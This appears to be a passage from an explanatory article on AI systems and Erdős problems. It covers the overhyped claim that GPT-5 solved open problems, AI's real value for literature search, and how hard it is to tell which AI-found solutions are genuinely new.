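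The error arose from a change in wording. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that the problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then called them "previously unsolved" and said they had all been open for decades. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called the episode an embarrassing blunder.

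Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He caught the error because he ran the list and knew what he had meant by "open". A number theorist who checked only the proofs would have missed it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes Sawhney and Sellke's account of these finds under the heading "Deep literature search".

The exaggeration drew attention away from GPT-5's real ability to find old solutions in the literature. Specialists had overlooked these solutions for years, sometimes because the papers containing them never mentioned Erdős. Google's Gemini found one in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. The Decoder reported that Terence Tao saw tedious work such as literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. According to Howlett, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved by February 2026, mostly through such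 searches.

Checking that a result is new is hard even for people who know the danger. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI's solution to Problem 333, which he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof, Quanta Magazine reports.

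The people who set a test can make the same mistake. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians challenged AI systems with ten problems whose solutions they had not published. One came from Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, who had overlooked a partial proof on an archived copy of his website.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists about 60 cases in which an AI system solved an Erdős problem largely by itself and nobody has identified comparable earlier work. It lists about 25 others in which somebody found comparable earlier work only afterwards. So nearly 30 percent of the results that looked new at first turned out to have comparable precedents, and that share may rise as people keep searching.

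It is also uncertain which solutions are new and which were already in the literature. A team led by Google DeepMind tried Gemini on 700 problems marked as open, and the team's paper covered 13 of them. *From Solvers to Research* counts five apparently new solutions and eight from existing literature, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine.

Several inflated claims had given mathematicians good reason to be sceptical of the next one. In February 2026, Howlett wrote that AI was still nowhere near solving major open problems in mathematics. Three months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.
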